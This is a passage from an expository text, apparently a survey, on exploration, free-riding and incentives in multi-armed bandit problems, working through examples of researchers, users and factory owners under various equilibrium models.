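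Such exploration stops because a trial is useful to an agent only if it can change what she does later in her own stay. Suppose each agent has five choices and the beliefs start at Beta$(2,1)$ for the first arm and Beta$(1,1)$ for the second, with mean success rates of 67 and 50 percent. The second arm then fails in its first five trials, which lowers its mean to 14 percent. An agent can get at most four successes from it before her last choice, and these would raise its mean to only 5/11, or 45 percent. If the first arm stays well above that, the second cannot overtake it during her stay, so she leaves it alone. The next agent inherits the same record and also has five choices, so she leaves it alone too, as does every agent after her.

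An agent may sometimes choose the arm that looks worse, so the fact that the second arm cannot overtake the first does not by itself rule out trying it. Suppose she starts with the second arm. Even after a success it would still trail, so she would use the first arm next. The order of results does not matter to her, so she could just as well use the first arm first and the second arm second. But after a success with the first arm she would do better to use it again, so her original plan was not the best one. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins extend this reasoning to stays of any length, and assume a small selection cost to deal with plans that involve skipping.

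They define failure as the case where the arm that looked worse at the start is better by at least some margin, yet agents use it at most $N$ times in total, no matter how many arrive. (Both success rates must also keep some distance from 0 and 1.) If the beliefs about that arm start at Beta$(a_2,b_2)$, $N$ is $1+\lfloor (m-1)\,b_2/a_2\rfloor$, which is 5 in the example. Failure occurs if the second arm is truly better, its first $N$ results are all failures, and the expected reward of the first arm never drops by more than a quarter of its initial lead. By a martingale argument like the one above, the last condition holds with probability at least a quarter of the initial lead. Because the arms are independent, all three conditions can hold together with positive probability. A company that waits for more data on the second arm may therefore never get it. When selection costs are small,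 this also makes expected regret grow in proportion to the number of agents.

But the probability can be very small. The bound that Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins prove falls exponentially with $m$, because it takes more early failures to discourage people who stay longer. In the example, an arm that succeeds 75 percent of the time fails five times in a row in about one case in a thousand. Three failures in a row would be enough, and that happens in one case in 64. How fast the true probability falls with $m$ is an open question, so the result matters most for people who make only a few choices.

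The result also requires agents to see the full public record, or at least each arm's number of uses and average outcome. Nobody has worked out in general what happens when they see only part of the record, even for agents who choose once. The proof relies on Beta beliefs, although Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins expect the result to hold more widely. With more than two arms, they also assume that two of them look much better than the rest from the start.

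The selection cost stops agents from experimenting when they have nothing to gain. An agent who needs one success and already has it gains nothing from her remaining turns. If there were no selection cost, she could not skip, and she chose at random when indifferent, she would keep trying both arms, and the crowd would learn which was better. Any selection cost, however small, makes her stop. Even without a cost, she stops if she prefers to skip when indifferent, at least when agents have two choices each.

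### When greedy choice does learn

In all these models, agents learn nothing about one arm from a result with the other. That changes if everyone knows the two success rates add up to 100 percent. Agents who stick with an arm that succeeds 40 percent of the time will then eventually realize that the other succeeds 60 percent of the time, and they will switch without anyone having explored.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when a greedy crowd can get stuck on an inferior arm, if there is a finite list of possibilities for the arms' average rewards. This can happen when the list contains a *decoy*, a possibility in which an inferior arm has its true average reward but is the best arm. Agents who settle on that arm see nothing that conflicts with the decoy. Suppose there are two arms, and the worse one succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the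 two rates must add up to 100 percent, that arm cannot be the best, so there is no decoy. If the list allows the other arm's rate to be 30 percent, that possibility is a decoy. The crowd's regret grows no faster than $\log T$ when there are no decoys, but if there is one, a crowd that starts with a single result from each arm has some chance of using the wrong arm forever.

Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every problem where rewards depend linearly on known features of the arms, and in almost every problem where agents know only that similar arms have similar rewards. Problems without decoys are so easy that nearly any sensible rule solves them, so solving them is little evidence that the greedy rule is a good one. Greedy crowds can also do well when there are very many arms and a lot of them are nearly as good as the best, because a crowd that wrongly gives up on one good arm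 can find another.

Exploration is more likely to continue when users differ. Suppose the record includes each user's traits, and rewards depend linearly on them. One phone suits people who care about battery life and another suits people who care about the camera, so self-interested users try both. Their reports then help to predict how well either phone would suit someone else. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) add random variation of size $\sigma$ to the traits. If there are $d$ traits and the same formula gives the rewards for every arm, greedy regret is very likely to stay below about $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$, even with no initial data. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples this bound. If each arm has its own formula, the users need a few results from every arm before they start.

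Slivkins and colleagues use decoys to explain such findings. If traits vary in every direction, the users' results determine the whole formula, so no decoy can exist. But if an arm's appeal depends on something the other arms lack, users can't learn about it from those arms' results, and a decoy can exist again. The shared formula matters as much as the variety, because if similar users merely get similar rewards, greedy choice can fail in almost every case, however diverse the users are.

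It may be hard to know in advance whether a group of users is diverse enough. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that with two arms, linear rewards and enough variety, the greedy rule is asymptotically optimal. For other cases they propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that follows the greedy rule, tests whether the resulting data are rich enough, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if they are not. A company could run a similar test on its users' choices, but if the data fell short, it would still have to give users a reason to explore.

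## Free-riding among learners who watch one another

Long-lived learners, unlike short-stay users, stay long enough to use what they learn. But if they see one another's results, each would rather someone else did the exploring. Economists determine how much exploration still happens by working out what each learner does when she expects the others to act in their own interests too.

### Four researchers and one method

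The researcher in the earlier example can earn 1 a year from routine work or try a new method that, if sound, produces a result worth 2 about once a year. She starts at even odds that the method is sound and has a discount rate of 0.25. Suppose she now has three colleagues with the same choice, beliefs and patience, and the method is sound for all of them or for none. Everyone sees who works on it and who succeeds, so they always share one belief $p$, and the first breakthrough proves to all four that the method is sound. Cripps and colleagues analysed this game with cases in mind such as health authorities that try a new drug on some of their patients and read one another's results.

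Each player $n$ spends a fraction $k_n$ of her time on the method, and $K$ is the sum of these fractions. As long as nobody succeeds, the odds against the method grow by a factor of $e^{\lambda Kt}$ over a time $t$, so four full-time researchers become discouraged four times as fast as one. The total work they do before giving up depends only on the beliefs at which they start and stop, not on how fast they work. A group can go wrong by doing too little work or by taking too long over it.

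Let $u_n(p)$ be the value of a player's position, as a payoff per year. The *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation* writes this as the value of acting now plus the value of what she learns:

$$u_n(p)=\max_{0\le k_n\le 1}\Bigl\{\underbrace{(1-k_n)s+k_n\,gp}_{\text{acting now}}+\underbrace{(k_n+K_{-n})\,b(p,u_n)}_{\text{what she learns}}\Bigr\}.$$

Here $K_{-n}$ is the time the others spend on the method, and $b$ is the same expected benefit of exploring that a lone learner has.

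Writing $c(p)=s-gp$ for the pay she gives up when she works on the method, we can rearrange the equation as

$$u_n(p)=s+K_{-n}\,b(p,u_n)+\max_{0\le k_n\le 1}k_n\bigl[b(p,u_n)-c(p)\bigr].$$

The middle term is her benefit from her colleagues' work, which she gets whether or not she does any herself, so her decision depends only on the last term. She works on the method if $b$ is greater than $c$, ignoring the $b$ that each colleague would also gain from her work.

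### What the group would choose

If the players agreed to maximize their average payoff, they would count everyone's gain. A unit of work costs $c$ once and brings a benefit of $b$ to each of the $N$ players, so they should all work while $Nb$ exceeds $c$, and then all stop. At the stopping belief, their position is worth exactly $s$ and its slope is zero, just as for a lone learner, so $b$ is $\lambda p(g-s)/r$. Setting $N$ times this equal to $s-gp$ gives

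$$p_N^*=\frac{rs}{(r+N\lambda)(g-s)+rs}.$$

With $N=1$ this is the single learner's cut-off belief, 1/6 in the example. With four researchers it is 1/18. At that belief, a year of work costs 8/9 in lost pay. Breakthroughs come at a rate of 1/18 a year, and one would be worth 4 to each researcher, or 16 to the group. The group's expected gain from the year of work is therefore also 8/9.

The odds against the method are then 17 to 1. Starting from even odds, the group reaches that point after $\ln 17$, or 2.83, years of total work, which takes four people eight and a half months. The group misses a sound method with probability 1/17, compared with 1/5 for a lone researcher.

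But the researchers won't keep to this plan unless something holds them to it. Suppose they have had no success and their belief has fallen to 40 percent. A researcher who works for another year would give up 0.20. If everyone follows the plan, that year is worth about 0.12 to each of the four, or 0.49 in all. The group gains from the work, but each researcher does better by returning to her routine job and reading about her colleagues' progress.

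### Part-time exploration

Economists usually look for a *Markov perfect equilibrium* of this game. In such an equilibrium, each player's action depends only on the current shared belief, and no player could do better at any belief by changing her own strategy. Cripps and colleagues prove that all such equilibria are inefficient and that only one is symmetric, with every player using the same strategy.

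In the symmetric equilibrium, the players can't all work full-time until they reach 1/6. Just above that belief, each would see three colleagues at work and stop. Nor can they all stop earlier, because then each would be on her own, and a researcher on her own would carry on. So they work part-time, just enough to leave one another indifferent between working and waiting. A player is indifferent when $b=c$, and the rearranged equation then becomes $u=s+K_{-n}c$. Since the other $N-1$ players each work a fraction $k$ of their time,

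$$k(p)=\frac{u(p)-s}{(N-1)\,c(p)}.$$

In the example, all four researchers work full-time for about two weeks, until their belief falls to 46 percent, and then begin to reduce their effort. When their belief reaches one third, each spends about 10 percent of her time on the method. Together they do 0.39 of a full-time job, although any one of them would still work full-time if she were alone.

Free-riding gets worse as the number of researchers grows. To keep one researcher indifferent, the others must together do a fixed amount of work, however many of them there are. At a belief of one third, two researchers would do 0.58 of a full-time job between them, and a hundred would do 0.29.

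The group has the same cut-off as the single learner, a belief of 1/6, so it does no more work in total than one person would. As the belief approaches 1/6, the players reduce their effort so fast that the belief never reaches it. Cripps and colleagues compare this to a joint paper on which each co-author does less and less without ever withdrawing. The researchers need about 2.1 years to do their first full year of work, and some fourteen years to do 1.4 years' worth. They are ahead of a lone researcher for roughly the first nine months and behind her after that.

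| | Belief at which work stops | Total work without success | Chance of missing a sound method | Time taken | Value per researcher at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher alone | 1/6 | 1.61 years | 1/5 | 1.61 years | 1.27 a year |
| Four who cooperate | 1/18 | 2.83 years | 1/17 | 0.71 years | 1.39 a year |
| Four in symmetric equilibrium | 1/6 | 1.61 years | 1/5 | never finished | 1.30 a year |

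Each researcher is still slightly better off than alone, because she shares the work. A company that wants to know whether the method works gains much less from the extra people. If the four couldn't see one another's results, each would work for up to 1.61 years, and they would all miss a sound method only once in 625 times.

### Taking turns

Players can do better if they take different roles. Suppose there are two researchers, Ana and Bea, and each works on the method either full-time or not at all. Cripps and colleagues give formulas for an equilibrium of this kind. With the numbers above, both work for the first two months, until their belief falls to 41 percent. Ana then works alone for about six weeks, until it falls to 38 percent. After that, Bea works alone for nearly fourteen months, until it reaches 1/6. She gives up about 17 months after they started, two months sooner than a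 lone researcher would.

It isn't an equilibrium for Ana to stop at 41 percent and leave the rest to Bea. In the last stretch, Bea will work alone and Ana will get all the news without working, so when the belief is 38 percent, Ana's position is worth 1.23 a year and Bea's only 1.14. Ana is willing to work to bring that stretch closer and Bea would like to put it off, so Ana works and Bea rests before it begins.

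Bea therefore works, rests and works again as the belief falls. A lone learner never does this, because she works only while the belief is above a single cut-off. Cripps and colleagues prove that, with any number of players, no equilibrium has everyone following such a cut-off rule.

In this game, players who swap roles only a finite number of times always give up at 1/6, because whoever has the last turn knows nobody will explore after her and stops where a lone researcher would. Swapping still saves time. If Ana and Bea share the last stretch more equally, each has less to gain by holding back before it, so they work side by side for longer. Even the most unequal schedule gives a higher average payoff than part-time work, at least at the beliefs where part-time workers would be dividing their time. With frequent swaps, everyone gains except the person with the last turn, who has to explore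 alone just above 1/6.

If the players swap roles infinitely often, they can keep exploring after the belief falls below 1/6. Their turns get shorter and shorter, so infinitely many fit into a finite time and no turn is the last. Each player does her small share because the other starts only once the belief has fallen far enough, and it doesn't fall if she shirks. A player in the middle of her turn can even become better off as the belief falls, because her next free ride is getting closer.

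Four researchers could in this way stop at a belief as close to 1/18 as they liked, which would cut the chance of missing a sound method from 1/5 to almost 1/17. But below 1/6 they would work one at a time, so getting from there to nearly 1/18 would take about 1.2 years, while four people working together could do it in under four months. The gain also depends on swapping infinitely often, which no real team can do. If the schedule has a last turn, the person who has it stops at 1/6. The person before her then expects no further work below that belief, so she stops there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, and the whole gain disappears.

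### Exploring to bring the others back

Colleagues can also make a player explore more, because if her results persuade others to explore later, she will learn from what they do. Bolton and Harris call this the *encouragement effect*. In their model, payoffs from the risky arm fluctuate continuously around an unknown average, bringing both good and bad news. A player who would be indifferent between the two arms on her own strictly prefers the risky one when others are watching.

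The effect occurs only if her exploring makes the others more likely to explore later, and their exploring is then useful to her. The second condition fails for the four researchers. Only a breakthrough can bring discouraged colleagues back to the method, but a breakthrough proves that the method is sound, so she has nothing left to learn from them.

Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, make breakthroughs less conclusive by letting a bad arm produce them occasionally too. Suppose an unsound method also produces a result, on average once every five years. By their formulas, a lone researcher would now give up when her belief that the method is sound fell to about 15 percent, while four who cooperated would continue until it fell to 6 percent. If a researcher has a success just as she is about to give up at 15 percent, the belief jumps to 48 percent.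 The method's expected payoff is then higher than that of routine work even in the short run, so all her colleagues return to it. Since the chance that it is unsound is still about even, she can learn a lot from their results.

Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this game somebody explores beyond the point where a lone player would stop. Suppose that nobody did. A success at that point would then lead to a belief at which each player has colleagues working alongside her, so it would be worth more to her than to a lone player. Exploring would cost her the same as it costs a lone player, who is just indifferent. She would therefore want to continue, which contradicts the assumption. (The same game still has no equilibrium in which everyone uses a simple cut-off, and all its equilibria are still inefficient.)

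Bad news can also restore the effect. Suppose several factory owners can each install a machine whose design may be faulty, and they all grow more confident in it as long as nobody has a breakdown. Hörner and Skrzypacz consider what one owner should do if the others each act as they would alone, using the machine only when their confidence in it is above some threshold. Just above the threshold, she can wait for the others' results. Just below it, nobody else is using the machine, but if she runs hers for a short time without a breakdown, everyone's confidence rises above the threshold and the others start. She can still learn from their results, because the design might be faulty after all.

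As her confidence rises, her best reply is therefore to avoid the machine, then use it, then leave it to the others, and finally use it again. With conclusive good news, she gains nothing by using the machine just below the threshold, because work without a breakthrough moves the belief further from the point at which the others would join in. In the symmetric equilibrium with bad news, players use the machine over a wider range of beliefs than a lone player would, but still less than would be best for the group. Once they are confident enough, they all use it full-time, just as a cooperating group would.

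Whether watching others makes people explore more or less at a given belief therefore depends partly on the kind of news they expect. We can't assume that the bleak result for the four researchers holds in product testing, for example, where a single success rarely settles anything. But encouragement can't be expected to solve the free-riding problem either. In Bolton and Harris's symmetric equilibrium, as the number of players grows, each player's exploration shrinks to zero at every belief where the risky arm's expected immediate payoff is lower than the safe arm's.

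### Where free-riding loses

*Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) describes a game in which encouragement can outweigh free-riding. The players develop technologies along a line, and each technology's quality differs slightly and randomly from that of the one before. A player can spend her time extending the line, which earns her nothing directly, or using the best technology anyone has found. Everyone can copy every discovery. The players keep exploring while the latest technology is not too far behind the best one, and become discouraged when the gap grows.

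As in Keller and Rady's game, somebody always explores when a lone player would have stopped. Nobody free-rides all the time, because a player who never explored would want to start when the others gave up, hoping to find something good enough to get them exploring again.

If the expected payoff from technologies rises with distance along the line and the players are patient enough, adding players eventually makes all of them explore full-time over an ever wider range of gaps. Otherwise they free-ride, and in a large enough team nobody explores full-time, even when the latest technology is the best yet. Li attributes the difference from earlier games to innovation. A bandit with a fixed set of arms can never yield more than its best arm, so extra explorers soon have little to add, whereas here they can keep finding something better. Full-time exploration in large teams therefore requires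 payoffs without a ceiling, which few product trials have.

Klein (2010), in *Strategic Learning in Teams*, finds another exception, with only two players and a third arm. Two methods rest on opposite hypotheses, so exactly one of them is sound, and each player can work on either or do routine work. If $g/s$ is at least $4(r+\lambda)/(2r+3\lambda)$, the players have an equilibrium in which they do exactly what a cooperating group would do. With the numbers above, the threshold is 1.43 and the researchers' ratio is 2, so they meet it. When the stakes are this high, routine work is so unattractive that the players can ignore it. Each then does best to work on whichever method looks more promising, which is also best for the group. Free-riding does harm when the safe option is attractive enough that people choose it while they wait for others to experiment.

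### Players who are in no hurry

Much of the encouragement effect comes from impatience, since a player explores partly to get the others' information sooner. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) studies players who don't discount the future at all. Such a player minimizes her expected regret, which is her total shortfall compared with someone who knew from the start which arm was better, averaged over everything she thinks possible. This total would normally be infinite, so Keller and Rady also give the players a trickle of free information, such as published articles might provide. Its rate, $k_0$, is the number of full-time explorers who would produce the same amount of information.

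The symmetric equilibrium then has a simple formula. Let $m$ be what the risky arm is expected to pay now and $f$ the expected payoff of someone who knew the truth. When $m$ is below $s$, a player's incentive to explore is

$$I=\frac{f-s}{s-m}.$$

She doesn't explore if $I$ is at most $k_0$, and she explores full-time if $I$ is at least $k_0+N-1$. In between, she spends a fraction $(I-k_0)/(N-1)$ of her time exploring.

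For the researchers, $f$ is $1+p$ and $m$ is $2p$, so $I=p/(1-2p)$. If the free information is worth a tenth of a full-time colleague, they stop exploring when their belief falls to 1/12, however many of them there are. At a belief of one third, each of four researchers spends 30 percent of her time on the method, three times as much as when they discounted the future. Patience, with some help from the free information, makes them explore more, but they still free-ride on one another and on the published articles. There is no encouragement effect, because a patient player doesn't care whether the others explore this year or in ten years. The type of news no longer matters either, since the formula is the same for breakthroughs, breakdowns and continuous fluctuations.

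### How much a free rider saves

Jung and colleagues measure regret on each problem separately rather than averaging it over beliefs, and they allow any number of arms. They ask how much regret one person can avoid by watching another who explores for herself and ignores everyone else.

A lone consistent learner's regret grows at least as fast as $\log t$. If she chooses between two products that satisfy her 60 and 30 percent of the time, she misses about 11 satisfying uses in the first thousand and 22 in the first million. By contrast, Jung and colleagues prove that a free rider can keep her expected regret below a fixed number forever.

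A learner who sees both the choices and the rewards of the person she watches can divide time into periods, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each period, she checks whether that person has tried every arm a required number of times, makes up any shortfall herself, and then uses the arm with the best average until the period ends. The required number rises by a fixed step each period. If that step is large enough, her chance of choosing wrongly falls by more than half each period, while the amount she could lose by choosing wrongly doubles. Her expected losses therefore shrink from one period to the next, and their sum is finite.

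For this to work, the person the free rider watches must, with high probability, try every arm at least some multiple of $\log t$ times. The multiple has to be larger when the arms are close in quality, because the free rider then needs more results to tell them apart. If the person she watches occasionally tries an arm too few times, it does her little harm, because she can make up the missing tries herself.

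A free-rider may not need to see the rewards. She can use whichever arm the other learner has used most, which someone could do from sales figures alone. This works if the other learner's actual losses stay small relative to the number of rounds $t$, with a probability of failure that falls faster than $1/t$. UCB learners meet this condition if they explore enough.

This copying rule can fail even when the learner being copied has low expected regret. Jung and colleagues imagine a learner who very occasionally spends a long period using the arm that looks worst. These lapses become rarer as the periods get longer, so her expected regret still grows only like $\log t$. But after a lapse, the bad arm is her most-used arm, and her imitator keeps copying it. The imitator's expected loss in each period doesn't shrink, so the imitator's total loss keeps growing. A free rider who looked at the rewards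 would notice that the arm was bad.

People with different tastes are harder to copy. In the linear version of the problem, an arm's reward depends on its features and on the weight each person gives to them. Suppose one phone user cares only about the battery and another only about the camera. A third, who cares about both, can add their results and keep her regret bounded if the other two have each tried every phone often enough. More generally, this works only if her weights are a combination of other people's weights. Large multiples in that combination magnify the noise in the other people's results, so those people must have explored more.

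She also has to know what the others care about. If she sees a man enjoying a restaurant but doesn't know whether he likes noise, his pleasure could mean that the place is lively or that it is quiet, so it doesn't help her if she wants quiet. Jung and colleagues construct a case in which the free rider's regret must grow like $\log t$, as it would if she were alone. They prove the same for a free rider who knows everyone's tastes and sees every choice but not the rewards, even when the people she watches explore plenty and do well. Sales figures, which show choices but not rewards, are therefore enough when everybody wants the same thing but may not be when tastes differ.

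These theorems measure the incentive to free-ride, but they do not describe an equilibrium, because the explorer never reacts to being watched. If she also watched the free rider, the record they both rely on might stop growing. The fixed number can also be large when the best two arms are close, so the saving may take a long time to appear.

A company that watches a trial learns little from free riders, even when somebody else explores. With two products, a user whose regret stays bounded tries the worse one only a limited number of times on average, however long the trial lasts, so nearly all her data concern the product that everyone is already using.

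## How agents can keep one another exploring

In the equilibria of the last section, players' actions depend only on the current belief, so colleagues treat a researcher who spent the past month reading their results the same as one who spent it working on the new method. People who meet repeatedly can do better, because they can respond to what others did earlier. They can also choose what to show one another. When they have no money to hand out and nobody to advise them, these are their main tools against free-riding.

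### Stopping when somebody shirks

Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, let players' strategies depend on everything that has happened. Each player commits to one arm for a short period, sees what everybody did and earned, and chooses again. In the normal state, they all use the risky arm as long as their belief that it is good is above a threshold. If one of them takes the safe arm when she shouldn't, everyone moves to a punishment state, where nobody explores unless they are almost sure that the risky arm is good. After each period in which everyone complies, a public lottery may return them to the normal state. Economists call this kind of equilibrium *strongly symmetric*, because all players, including the one who shirked, do the same thing after any history. Hörner and colleagues prove that when the periods are very short, no other equilibrium gives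 a higher average payoff.

In the example of the four researchers, one breakthrough proves that the method is sound. When their belief that it is sound has fallen to 30 percent, the method pays 0.6 a year on average, against 1 for routine work. A researcher who switched to routine work for a week would therefore gain less than 0.01 of a year's routine pay. Her position is worth about 1.13 a year while all four work on the method. If the others respond by stopping too, it can fall to the 1.06 a year that she could get alone, so she keeps working on the method.

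This threat fails at beliefs below 1/6, where a lone researcher would give up. Suppose the four agree to continue to some lower belief, and consider the last period before they reach it. They will all stop after that period anyway if nobody succeeds, and if somebody does, they will know the method is sound and all use it forever. A researcher who shirks in that period therefore loses only the chance of her own breakthrough, which isn't enough to keep her exploring below 1/6. All four shirk, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period until they are back to stopping at 1/6.

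Until then, however, they all work full-time and finish their 1.61 years of joint work in under five months, whereas in the symmetric Markov equilibrium they never finish it. By the formulas of Hörner and colleagues, each researcher's position at the start is worth 1.36 a year, compared with 1.30 in that equilibrium and 1.39 if they cooperated fully. This eliminates most of the loss from free-riding, though they still miss a sound method as often as one person would.

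When a success is less conclusive, the threat reaches further. Suppose again that an unsound method also produces a result about once every five years. After a success the players are still unsure, so they may still be able to punish a shirker by stopping. They can do so credibly if the belief is still at or below the point where a lone player would give up, because then nobody wants to explore if the others don't. Write $p_N^*$ for the belief at which a cooperating group of $N$ would stop, $p_1^*$ for a lone player's cut-off, and $j(p)$ for the belief after a success at $p$. The players can come as close as they like to the efficient outcome if and only if

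$$j(p_N^*)\le p_1^*.$$

Four researchers don't meet this condition. If they cooperated, they would stop when the belief fell to 6 percent, where a success would lift it to 25 percent, well above the lone cut-off of 15.5 percent. The best they can do in equilibrium is to stop at about 8 percent. Eight researchers meet the condition because they would stop at 3.4 percent if they cooperated, and a success there would lift the belief only to 15.1 percent. Adding players can therefore eliminate free-riding here, whereas it made free-riding worse in the Markov equilibria.

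If payoffs fluctuate continuously, as in Bolton and Harris's model, the players can always get arbitrarily close to efficiency. Over a short period, the belief is about as likely to rise as to fall, but it moves only a little, so good news leaves it in the range where the others can credibly stop exploring. A player who shirks for a period of length $\Delta$ gains an amount proportional to $\Delta$ but loses future benefits of at least order $\Delta^{3/4}$, which is far larger when $\Delta$ is tiny. The free-riding that Bolton and Harris found therefore depends on the assumption that players ignore the past. Hörner and colleagues conjecture that the same efficiency result holds for machines that may break down.

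They also warn that their results hold only as the periods become very short, and that other ways of dividing up time might give different answers. The same game has equilibria in which each player does no better than she would alone, and players may settle on one of these even when they could reach a better one.

A cruder remedy is to make any switch to the safe arm permanent. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that if all results are also public, the efficient outcome is an equilibrium. A player who leaves can't use what the others discover later, so she can't free-ride on their exploration.

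### Hiding effort

All of this assumes that players see one another's effort, but they sometimes explore more when they can't. Suppose the four researchers start out believing the method has a 50 percent chance of working, and all plan to work on it for three months. If nobody succeeds, their belief falls to 27 percent. If they see that one of them was idle, it falls only to 32 percent, because less work has failed. Her colleagues are then more willing to continue, so shirking gets her some extra work from them later. If they can't see that she was idle, their belief falls to 27 percent anyway, so shirking doesn't get her that extra work.

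*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies teams whose members work on a joint project without seeing one another's effort. Each member bears the burden of her own effort, but all benefit when anyone succeeds, so they can free-ride on the success itself as well as on the information. In the symmetric equilibrium, members work too little and too late, though more than they would if effort were visible. Effort dwindles while the project has not succeeded but never quite ends, and bigger teams take longer to succeed. In this model, deadlines help, but closer monitoring may not. A distant deadline may do little, however. In *Delay and deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014), partners know privately whether their own efforts have succeeded, and those without a success free-ride when the deadline is far off.

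The argument reverses with bad news. Suppose the four are testing a machine that, if faulty, breaks down about once per year of use. Three months without a breakdown raise their confidence from 50 to 73 percent if they all use it, but only to 68 percent if they see that one of them didn't. Visible shirking now discourages the others, which penalizes the shirker, and hiding effort would remove that penalty. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that players exert more effort in this case when they can see one another's effort.

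The shirker's own belief also affects whether she keeps shirking. If she is secretly idle while the team waits for a breakthrough, she becomes more optimistic than her colleagues, because she knows that less work has failed than they think, and this gives her a reason to return to work. When the team is watching for breakdowns instead, secret idleness makes her more pessimistic than her colleagues, so she has even less reason to start.

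Players might also have to pay to see one another's work. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) analyses two players in a setting where any breakthrough is conclusive. If the players exchange results only when both pay, they do so only at intermediate beliefs, where information is worth most to them. Total exploration rises with the price, and at some prices they learn faster than if they always shared or never did. But a player would never pay to show her own results, for the same reason that conclusive breakthroughs rule out the encouragement effect.

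### Exploring to look successful

In the opposite case, players see one another's choices but not the results. In 2016, Hörner and Skrzypacz called this problem largely unsolved. It is hard because the others can't tell whether a player who keeps using the risky arm has succeeded or is still trying, and she knows that they will draw conclusions from her choices.

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille gave a partial answer in 2007, assuming that a player who switches to the safe arm can never return. While both players remain, each compares a belief based only on her own results with a cut-off that never rises over time. She becomes more tolerant of her own failures because the other player's persistence suggests good results. Once the other player quits, she takes that as bad news and then faces an ordinary one-player problem. But players in this game would sometimes like to return to the risky arm,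 which they can't do under this assumption.

*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) drops this assumption. Suppose Ana and Bea take turns choosing between a risky arm and a safe one. The risky arm costs 1 to try. If it is good, half of all tries pay 4, and if it is bad, none do. The safe arm costs nothing and pays nothing. Both start out believing the risky arm is equally likely to be good or bad, and each values a payoff half as much if it comes one round later.

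By the formulas of Renault and colleagues, a lone player keeps trying while her belief is at least 40 percent. The players start at even odds, and one failure that both can see lowers their belief to a third. If results are public, they therefore stop after one try, although two would be best for them jointly. If results are private, they make two tries. Suppose Ana tries and fails. Bea sees only that Ana tried, which Ana would have done in any case, so Bea still thinks the odds are even and tries too. Ana stops on her next turn, and Bea can then infer that Ana failed.

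Ana could also bluff by trying the arm again after a failure. Bea would conclude that Ana had succeeded and would continue. Ana could then stop and learn from Bea's next choice whether Bea had found anything, so she would get the results of two tries by making one. Renault and colleagues define the *encouragement cut-off* as the belief at which a player is just willing to try again if doing so leads the other player to make one more try. Here it is 38 percent, slightly below the lone player's 40 percent. Ana's belief after a failure is only a third, so she doesn't bluff, and Bea is right to infer Ana's results from her choices. With other numbers, bluffing would be worthwhile, Bea would have to allow for it, and the players might have to choose partly at random.

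Renault and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the players explore at least as much as they would if results were public. But the players can't encourage each other forever. If both were going to continue regardless of their results, neither would learn anything from the other's persistence, and each would eventually stop after enough failures of their own.

Agents can also explore too much. Renault and colleagues first found that, in equilibria without random choices, the number of tries on a bad arm lies between the joint optimum and twice the optimum. The revised version, *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026), allows for up to two tries fewer than the optimum, which hardly matters when the optimum is large. The upper limit is twice the optimum because each player may count only her own failures, and both then do a search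 that one could have done. For some parameter values, the number of tries comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

These bounds assume that a player who sees the other take the safe arm concludes that the other has had no success. They also apply only when an equilibrium without random choices exists, and when players are very patient it often doesn't. The bounds are on the number of tries, not on payoffs. Even when Ana and Bea make the right number of tries, each learns of the other's successes late, because she has to wait for the other's next choice.

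If the players can talk, keeping quiet about successes for a while may help keep them exploring. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016) describes a result by Heidhues, Rady and Strack in which players reach the fully cooperative outcome this way, provided they start out optimistic enough. Suppose two of the researchers are 90 percent sure that their method is sound. If they cooperated, they would give up after 4.4 years of combined work without a breakthrough, 2.2 years each. A researcher who hears nothing from her colleague can count only her own failures, which lower her belief to exactly 50 percent over 2.2 years. Until then, she expects the method to yield at least as much as routine work even in the short run, so she has reason enough to continue. If she could also see her colleague's failures, she would be tempted to free-ride much earlier.

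In Dong's model, both players see all results, but one also gets a private signal about the risky arm at the start. If his signal is bad, he may still put a lot of effort into the risky arm to look optimistic. The longer he does, the more the other player suspects that his signal was good, and she may increase her own effort even though neither has had a success. A planner with a precise enough signal would raise the players' total welfare more by giving it to one of them than by giving it to both.

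### Results in exchange for exploration

Players can also share their results on purpose and exclude anyone who hasn't explored. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) presents such a scheme, called CAOS (Collaborating Agents with Optimistic Stopping). It is meant for groups such as hospitals that pool trial data, or AI agents that do similar tasks for different users.

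In the model, $m$ agents face the same $K$ arms for $T$ rounds and start with the same beliefs. They can withhold results but can't forge them. They all know a group algorithm, which assigns an arm to each member, and the best rule for an agent playing alone. Each round goes as follows.

1. Each member works out what she can expect from the remaining rounds if she stays, and what she could expect alone. If staying is no better, she leaves for good and shares nothing more.
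2. Those who stay pull the arms that the group algorithm assigns to them.
3. They show one another which arms they pulled. The others exclude anyone who pulled the wrong arm or won't show hers.
4. The remaining members show one another their rewards.
5. Each of them passes on every reward she has received to all the others.

Suppose four users will each use a product twice, choosing each time between the original products A and B. A satisfies them 60 percent of the time, and B, which they haven't tried, looks slightly worse. Alone, each would use A twice and expect 1.20 satisfying uses. If all four try B first, pool their results and then choose the better product, each expects 0.55 satisfying uses from the first try and 0.67 from the second, for a total of 1.22. This is more than 1.20, so they pass the first test and stay.

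A user could do better still by taking A first and then seeing the results of the three who tried B. She would get 0.60 and then 0.66, or 1.26 in total. She could do this if members showed their rewards before their choices, because the others would notice only after she had seen their results. Under CAOS, the others see that she took A and exclude her before they show any rewards. She then gets 1.20 on her own, so she does better to try B.

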